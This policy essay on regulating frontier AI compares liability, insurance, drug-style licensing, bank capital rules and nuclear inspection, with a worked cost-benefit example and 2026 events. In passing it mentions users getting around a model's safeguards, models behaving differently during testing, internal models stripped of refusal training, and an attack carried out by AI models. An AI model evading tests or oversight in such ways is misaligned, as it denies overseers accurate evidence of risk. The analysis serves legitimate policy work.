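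European countries that have joined the Paris Convention fund compensation for nuclear accidents in three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member states together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes about what counts as an AI incident. A large radiation leak is easier to recognise than a model's contribution to a cyberattack.

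### The law in 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. If a company withholds evidence, or the technology makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

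The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament decided not to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's rules.

In the United States, victims of AI accidents rely mainly on state tort law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have assigned liability for certain catastrophes more clearly, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, focuses on transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the change because incident reports would give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers never had.

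Insurers have been withdrawing from AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An exclusion doesn't free a developer from liability. A rich company may take more care when it has to pay for accidents itself, but it also loses the insurer as an outside inspector. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide the remaining requests quickly and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover.

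### Shields from lawsuits

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for safety work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers could no longer be sued over their customers' misuse of a model. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower bill in June 2025. It would have protected developers that published certain technical information from suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals made with their models.

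The effect of such a shield depends on when a company loses it. Suppose that half of the $1 billion in expected harm comes from customers' misuse. A permanent shield would cut the developer's expected liability to $500 million, just enough to remove its reason to wait. If the developer lost the certificate for skipping the tests, it would again face the full $1 billion. That would require the certifier to discover the missing tests, and a certifier that the developer chooses and pays has the same reasons to overlook problems as the auditors in Gujarat.

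Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would not reduce what a developer owes for causing harm.

American vaccine makers have been partly shielded from lawsuits since the 1980s, when Congress feared shortages because lawsuits had driven several of them out of the market. People injured by a childhood vaccine now claim first from a public fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose, and can sue the manufacturer only in limited circumstances. The case for shielding manufacturers is strong for vaccines because vaccination also protects people who haven't been vaccinated. Manufacturers also can't sell a vaccine until the government has examined the evidence and approved it.

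## Permission before release: licensing and the drug-approval precedent

Prior approval requires a company to get an authority's permission before it trains, uses or sells a product. Vaccine makers work under this rule. It takes the choice of release date away from the company, while fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums leave the company that choice and are meant to make a bad one expensive.

Requiring approval before release reverses the incentive in the running example. Without that requirement, the developer gains $500 million by skipping two months of tests. If it can't sell the model until an authority has accepted the results, skipping the tests gains it nothing. It has a reason to produce good evidence quickly, because every month without approval costs it $250 million.

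Licensing also makes enforcement easier. Outsiders see little evidence when a company skips tests, but anyone can see that a model is on sale without permission. If detection is almost certain, a fine just above $500 million deters the developer, which is half the fine needed when it has an even chance of escaping detection.

A company can still fake its evidence, as Volkswagen did for years, and an authority can let a company do too much of the checking itself, as the FAA did with Boeing. But a company that will need permission again next year has more to lose by cheating. Volkswagen confessed after officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

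### How the United States approves a drug

In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could normally go ahead.

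That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. The sedative caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey found the evidence weak. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, restarting the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe and Australia discovered the harm. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

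A new drug now goes through these steps:

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. It may start the trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients and look for benefits and side effects.
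4. In phase 3, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.
5. The company submits all its results. FDA staff analyse the data again, may inspect factories and trial sites, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
6. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects. The FDA can demand more studies, limit how doctors use the drug or withdraw its approval.

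The company bears the burden of proof throughout. The FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous, and a company with inconclusive results has to run another trial or give up. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, usually after around a decade. Companies abandon most of the others before applying for approval because they can see that the evidence won't be good enough.

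### Why drug companies still make money

Few industries face stricter rules about releasing products, yet large drug companies are unusually profitable. Fred Ledley and colleagues studied 35 of them and 357 other large American companies between 2000 and 2018. The median drug company kept 13.8% of its revenue as profit, compared with 7.7% for the others. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in about $29.5 billion in 2024, almost as much as the example developer's total revenue.

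Patents explain much of how drug companies stay profitable under mandatory approval. They keep copies off the market for 20 years, and the law can restore up to five years lost to trials and review. Approval also helps sell the product. Doctors can't test a new drug for hidden dangers, so without a trusted examiner many would keep prescribing older ones. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model is in a similar position.

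Delay would hurt AI developers more than drug makers. If a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it, a two-month delay is about 17% of its commercial life, compared with just over 1% for a drug that sells for twelve years. The loss would be smaller if every rival needed approval too, because replacement models would also arrive later.

### Peltzman's estimate of lost drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the difference to the law. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines. He also saw little sign that the law had kept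 out ineffective drugs, judging by how doctors' prescriptions of new drugs changed over time.

Other economists replied that the law was only part of the cause. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not introduced the same requirements. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, a large increase but well short of what would explain the whole American decline.

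Peltzman's measure of effectiveness was also doubtful, since doctors can go on prescribing a drug that doesn't work. The FDA had experts review 3,443 products that it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and based on their findings it classified 1,051 as ineffective.

His general point about incentives is harder to answer. An official who approves a harmful drug will face its victims, but one who delays a good drug will probably face nobody, because the patients it would have saved don't know that. Reviewers therefore have reason to be too cautious, as would an AI regulator.

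### Deadlines, industry fees and Vioxx

By the late 1980s a typical drug review took more than two years, and people with AIDS were protesting outside the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that in 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to ten months and kept a six-month target for urgent drugs. Critics said the arrangement made the FDA too dependent on the companies it judged. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that no law forced the FDA to meet the deadlines, but Congress made renewal of the fees depend partly on whether it did.

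Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues examined whether the deadlines led to mistakes. Of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, it approved 97 in the last two months before the deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of these and in 3% of the rest. The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before the deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The result depends on a small number of cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

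Haste is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more trouble later, but in the original figures, the drugs approved just before the deadline also did worse than those that missed it, according to *News Briefs*.

Faster review may still have been worthwhile overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. An AI regulator could reasonably accept deadlines and industry fees if it had enough staff to finish on time and the fees didn't depend on how fast it decided.

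The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, close to a deadline. A trial reported the next year found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, suggested that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA couldn't order a label change, so it negotiated with Merck over a warning until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. A team that included an FDA scientist estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

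In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new studies and label changes. Failures on the scale of Vioxx are rare. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, and cites an American figure of 16 out of 548, or 2.9%. But trials of a few thousand people can't reliably detect an uncommon side effect, so an approving authority also needs the power to act after approval.

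### The improvised gate of June 2026

Licensing was a respectable idea in AI policy in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for developing models as well as for releasing them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly favoured licences for the most powerful models before American politics turned against regulation.

The idea returned in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. In May, Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said that such models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

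President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit models for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days (an earlier draft allowed 90) and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) favours a mandatory system and objects that a voluntary one can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

Ten days later the government blocked a model anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, after giving officials an early look. After reports that users could get around the safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar access by any foreign national and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer's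 *License to model* (2026) reports that a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued the government over the lost access, and that officials reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6.

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers this improvised version worse. The FDA publishes its standards and must give reasons for its decisions, which can be appealed. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

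The episode is also poor evidence that a short review works. Officials had seen Fable before its release and, according to Anthropic, had assured the company it was safe. They learned of the weakness only days after the public got access.

### What a formal system would have to settle

A licensing law first has to define which models need approval. Computing power is easy to measure and known before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developer has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It expects that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make more sense later. Trump's order already takes that approach for cyberattack abilities, directing the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test and set the score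 at which a model qualifies for review.

Deciding what evidence is good enough would be much harder. Drug trials estimate risk by testing a drug on many patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. A developer would have to release a model about 300 times without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of it causing one was below 1%.

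Evidence about AI therefore has to be indirect. A developer might show that its model can't do a dangerous task even when experts try to make it, or that skilled attackers fail to get past its safeguards. Such evidence is strongest for cyberattacks because, as Just Security argues, a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. It is weaker for biological weapons, since nobody can run the full experiment, and weakest for loss of control, because a model may behave differently during testing. A regulator could start by requiring approval for cyber risks and add other risks as the tests improve. This would leave those other risks without an approval requirement for years, but a regulator that demanded proof of safety for every risk now would have to refuse every model or pretend that the proof existed.

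Someone must also have the authority to refuse a release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 paper that takes the FAA, the FDA and the nuclear regulator as its models, argues that American law would allow an approval system. Londoño objects that an agency that can stop a release can punish companies the government dislikes, and he thinks this is especially likely with a product that can write political speech.

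Anthropic suggests several ways to limit that power. The agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator who lacked independence or enough access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency couldn't rely on its own opinion of the risk, and might need a court order. These limits would protect companies from political revenge. They would also make the system weaker than drug approval, because a developer could release a model unless the agency objected, and the agency could object on grounds of risk only if the developer or evaluator had found a significant one. The choice of evaluator is therefore crucial, and Anthropic suggests that officials might assign highly rated evaluators at random in important cases.

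Finally, AI developers change their models far more often than drug companies change a pill. The FDA has some experience of this with medical devices that use AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval of frontier models, notes that the FDA had approved over 800 such devices by May 2024. Their manufacturers can have a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without asking again. A frontier regulator could similarly require a new review only when an update adds dangerous abilities or weakens safeguards. It would need to compare each version with the last one it approved, because otherwise a developer could make a large change through a series of small updates that each required no permission.

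### Evaluations that can't stop a release

The mandatory evaluation in OpenAI's federal proposal would lapse if CAISI, the federal evaluator, missed its deadline. Even an evaluation finished on time couldn't block a release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide what to do and publish the findings along with its response.

Khan thinks this is closer to a government testing team with a disclosure rule than to a requirement for permission before release. She grants that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks publicity and later liability could discipline companies well enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The rule on missed deadlines also resembles the American drug law of 1938, which let a company sell a drug if an overworked reviewer did not respond in time.

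Suppose CAISI finds that the example developer's model is dangerous and that repairing it will take six months. At $250 million a month, waiting costs the developer $1.5 billion. A developer free to decide for itself would wait only if releasing the model would cost it more than that in lost customers and expected damages. A published warning would be powerful evidence in a later lawsuit, so a rich developer might well hold back, but one close to bankruptcy would have little to lose by going ahead.

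A law that forbids release can still be weak if the penalty is too small. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would prohibit a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it complied with a federal evaluation programme. The bill's text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over two months, the minimum fine would total only $60 million, so stopping the example developer would take a much higher fine or a court order.

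Anthropic's proposal would go further by letting the government block a release, as would a Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The European Commission can already restrict a model, but developers don't need its consent before releasing one.

### What two months of delay cost

If the example developer's model was already safe, a two-month review costs the developer $500 million and prevents no harm. Customers also lose by waiting for a better tool. If their loss is $300 million, the delay costs $800 million in total.

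The benefit depends on how often the review stops a dangerous model. In the example, releasing without the tests adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident. That 1% could be made up as follows: one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing the accident. Stopping a flawed model then prevents expected harm of

0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion

Call the share of reviewed models that the gate rightly stops *q*, the expected harm from each of those *H*, and the cost of delay per model *D*. The gate is worth having when

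*q* × *H* > *D*

With these figures, *q* must be above $800 million / $10 billion, or 8%. The table gives the results for every 100 models reviewed.

| Dangerous models stopped | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$60 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $80 billion | −$30 billion |
| 8 | $80 billion | $80 billion | 0 |
| 10 | $100 billion | $80 billion | +$20 billion |

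If the authority also mistakes five safe models for dangerous ones and holds each back for another six months, the delay costs a further $12 billion, and the approval requirement then has to stop more than nine dangerous models to be worthwhile.

Much of the disagreement about licensing is about *H*, the damage a flawed model could cause. If *H* is $1 trillion, licensing can justify its cost by stopping fewer than one model in a hundred. If the worst realistic accident would cost $10 billion, licensing is never worth its cost, because stopping all ten flawed models would prevent only $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $80 billion.

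The cost of delay also depends on how the review is designed. If the authority reviewed only the 20 most capable models out of 100, and eight of the ten flawed models were among them, it would prevent $80 billion of expected harm at a cost of $16 billion. Officials could also work alongside the company's own testers, so that the review added weeks instead of months. If half of the developer's $500 million would have been business taken from rivals, each delay would cost society only $550 million.

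The number of refusals understates the effect of requiring approval, because companies fix or abandon products they don't expect to pass. Most failed drugs are dropped before the FDA decides on them. An AI authority that refused nothing for five years might be useless, or it might have made every developer finish its tests, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

### Who can afford to wait

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies from new rivals. An established developer can keep selling its existing model while it waits for permission to sell the next one, but a start-up with a single product earns nothing during the wait and still has to pay for staff and computing. Khan compares mandatory evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power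 to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

This is partly true of the drug industry. Small companies discover many new drugs but often sell them to large companies that can pay for the final trials. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data, though it can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

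An exemption for small developers would reduce the problem. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up with little revenue wouldn't need to take part until it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and by then an evaluation would be a minor expense. However, a small company can train a dangerous model, and an exemption based on revenue would let it release that model without an evaluation. Paying for start-ups' evaluations from a public fund and giving start-ups priority in the queue would protect competition without leaving that gap.

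Advocates of licensing can reply that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so only a check before release could work. Unlike fines and lawsuits, licensing also doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for a catastrophe. The first argument is strong for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, but weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off within minutes, as Anthropic did with Fable.

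### Models that never reach the gate

None of these checks would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not selling the models that carried it out. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why models used inside a company can be more dangerous than those on sale. Developers often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They may also let the model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers and journalists, who notice when a public model misbehaves, cannot see an internal one.

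The Senate's risk evaluation bill tells evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but Kwon and Casper find that its penalties apply only once a company releases the model to outsiders. It is still an open question whether Europe's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Requiring permission before release could make matters worse if a developer used its best model for internal research while waiting for permission to sell it.

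American drug law once had a similar gap. While Kelsey was refusing to approve thalidomide for sale, the drug's American distributor was giving it to doctors for what the company called research. About 20,000 patients received it, and some later gave birth to children with deformities. The 1962 reforms therefore gave the FDA authority over human trials as well as sales.

The equivalent for AI would be permission to train a model or to use it internally. A 2025 proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs and later to submit a risk assessment. The runs might eventually need approval, as rocket launches do. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would be stricter from the start, pausing advanced development until a new federal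 regulator had rules and a review process in place. Under the draft that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the regulator would have complete access to developers' data centres, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

The authority would have to decide whether to permit training before anyone knew what the model could do, so it would be judging the company's precautions more than its product. Internal models also keep changing after training, as staff retrain them and connect them to new tools, with no release date at which an official could step in. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at power plants.

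## Continuous supervision and limits on growth: banks and nuclear plants

Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants watch the reactors while they run. If a plant's performance falls, they inspect it more closely, then restrict it, and can eventually have it closed. Regulators supervise banks similarly. A company under such supervision can't settle a breach with one payment, because its right to operate or expand depends on staying safe. Such supervision could also suit AI models that a company uses only internally.

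### How capital requirements work

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, with $90 million coming from depositors and $10 million from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay, the owners bear the first $10 million of losses.

| Loss on loans | Value of loans left | Owed to depositors | Owners' money left | Loss falling on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
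| 0 | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million | 0 |
| $6 million | $94 million | $90 million | $4 million | 0 |
| $10 million | $90 million | $90 million | 0 | 0 |
| $15 million | $85 million | $90 million | 0 | $5 million |

In the last row, depositors, a deposit insurance fund or taxpayers have to cover $5 million. If the owners had put in only $3 million at the start, they would have left $12 million for those groups to cover.

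A capital requirement sets a minimum for the owners' share of a bank's funding. If the minimum is 8%, owners with $10 million can support at most $125 million of loans, and they must put in more money or leave profits in the bank before it can grow further. After a loss of $6 million, the remaining $4 million supports only $50 million of loans, so the bank has to raise new capital or shrink, even if nobody has proved that it did anything wrong. The actual rules are more complicated, mainly because they require more capital for riskier loans.

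In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by making certain steps compulsory when a bank's capital falls too low. A bank whose capital drops below the minimum must restrict its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its capital keeps falling, supervisors can replace its managers, and once capital reaches 2% of assets, they normally have to take over the bank within 90 days.

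### Stress tests and plans for failure

A bank can have enough capital today and still be ruined by a recession. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, therefore calculates each year what a hypothetical crisis would do to the largest banks. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks tested would have lost about $550 billion, but all would have kept more than the minimum capital. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital, and one that doesn't hold enough faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

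If banks knew a test in detail, they could prepare for it, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. The Federal Reserve kept much of its method private partly for this reason, but in 2025, after banks sued, it proposed to publish its models.

Large banks must also plan how they could fail without a government rescue. In December 2016 regulators found Wells Fargo's plan inadequate for the second time that year. They barred the bank from setting up new foreign banking units or buying businesses other than banks until it improved the plan, which it did within months. It is uncertain whether such preparations would prevent a bailout in a real crisis. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports disagreement about whether the 2010 law that created a special procedure for winding up large financial firms had made bailouts more or less likely.

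### The limit on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo soon faced a much larger restriction. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in September 2016, less than 1% of that year's profit. Other abuses then came to light, including charges to hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they didn't need.

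In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It also told the bank to replace three directors, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). To have the limit removed, Wells Fargo had to make its board more effective and fix its systems for obeying the law and preventing operational failures. An outside firm then had to review the work, and the Federal Reserve made its own assessment (Wilson, 2025).

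The original order expected the outside review by September 2018, but the limit lasted more than seven years. The bank replaced its chief executive twice, hired about 10,000 more people for risk and control work and, by its own account, spent about $2.5 billion more a year on that work. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit on 3 June 2025. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review, according to Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026).

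Estimates of the lost profit vary widely:

- At first, the bank expected to lose up to $400 million in 2018.
- On the first trading day after the order its shares fell 9%, about five percentage points more than the market. That was roughly $16 billion, which also reflects what investors thought the order revealed about the bank.
- Bloomberg put the lost profit at about $4 billion by August 2020.
- Bank of America's assets grew by about 47% between the end of 2017 and early 2025. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, it would have made a little over $30 billion more. This is probably too high, because a bank with its reputation might have grown more slowly.

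Even the Bloomberg figure is more than twenty times the 2016 penalties. The Federal Reserve didn't have to work out what the bank had gained from its misconduct, and the cost to the bank kept rising until it fixed the problems. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, crediting the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable".

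It is harder to say how much of the improvement the limit caused. Wells Fargo had once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, and it paid billions of dollars in other penalties in the same years. The limit also let its existing business continue and did not end all of its abuses. In 2022 the consumer finance regulator ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts, some of them recent. The limit hurt customers too. When small firms needed emergency loans in the spring of 2020, the Federal Reserve had to relax the limit so that Wells Fargo could make them.

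### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. The government guaranteed every deposit and later charged other banks for much of the cost.

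The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the danger as the bank grew. When supervisors found weaknesses, they didn't do enough to get them fixed. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors decided in August 2022 to seek an agreement with the bank on its poor risk management, and were still drafting it seven months later.

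Barr, who led the review, also found that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls this one of the review's most interesting but also most nebulous conclusions. It was convenient for Barr, who joined the board only in 2022, after the change. But the slow drafting is documented, whatever caused it.

The compulsory steps of 1991 didn't help, because the bank's capital looked healthy. It reported core capital of 12% at the end of 2022, far above the minimum, but the rules let it leave out falls in the value of unsold bonds. On the bonds it meant to keep until they matured, those falls came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire capital. The automatic rule was tied to the wrong measure, and the people who could see the problem had to agree on each step before acting.

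### How the nuclear regulator grades reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to combine measurements with judgement. Under a system it introduced in 2000, each reactor's operator reports a set of performance indicators, which the commission marks green, white, yellow or red. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The commission also assigns colours to problems that inspectors find, according to how much they add to the risk of an accident.

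The colours determine how the commission responds. A reactor with only green marks gets routine inspections. One white mark brings an extra inspection of the problem behind it, while several white marks or a more serious mark bring larger inspection teams and meetings with senior officials. At the last step, the commission can order the plant to shut down. The extra inspections continue until the owner has dealt with the problem, so delay costs the owner money.

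This system has failed as well. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the coolant. All the plant's indicators had been green. The previous autumn, the commission's staff had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection of the lid, but then let the owner keep it running until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had done so largely to spare the owner expense.

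### Why one accident threatens every owner

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They started after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the accident helped stop the industry from expanding for three decades. In a speech that Taylor and Wolak quote, one company's chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity can come from other sources, so voters angry about one plant can demand that the government close them all. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 after an accident in Japan.

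Taylor and Wolak think banks have less of this fear. The public can't do without banks, so one bank's collapse may anger voters without threatening the others' survival.

The nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies and described its work as of 2010. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were INPO's permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other plants. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and up to two more writing their report. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, which the plants' owners paid. Because it matched the industry's salaries, it avoided the shortage of experts that most public regulators face.

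INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

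The grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants and the cost of interruptions. (Owners insure harm to the public separately, under the Price-Anderson Act.) The mutual had access to INPO's grades and charged less for sites with the best ones. No owner had tried to leave INPO, and one that did would have had to show that it had arranged equally good oversight and would probably have lost its cover.

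From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, but the owner resisted for years. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. INPO had influence over the company, but it had no legal power to close the plant and needed a regulator that did.

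The industry's record has improved greatly. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive told the oil spill inquiry in 2010 that the typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its former level. INPO was only partly responsible, because government rules also became stricter after 1979 and companies that ran many reactors took over plants from companies that ran only one.

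Secrecy is INPO's most debatable feature. At first it sent its reports to every company in the industry, but inspectors softened their wording because executives feared the consequences of candid criticism. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and the reports became franker. It tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems, but the public sees neither the reports nor the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

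Owners who share a reputation may also prefer to hide a problem. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, and they did.

### Did profit make nuclear plants less safe?

Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to local monopolies whose prices the states controlled. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

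Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after the transfers. Any industry-wide improvement would appear in both groups, so she could attribute a remaining difference to the change of owner if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Their safety records were similar before the transfers, which supports that assumption.

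The probability of a meltdown can't be observed, so Hausman used five other measures that owners would have trouble hiding. The figures below come from an earlier version of her study, which covered 103 reactors and appeared in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013).

| Measure | Estimated change after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
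| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

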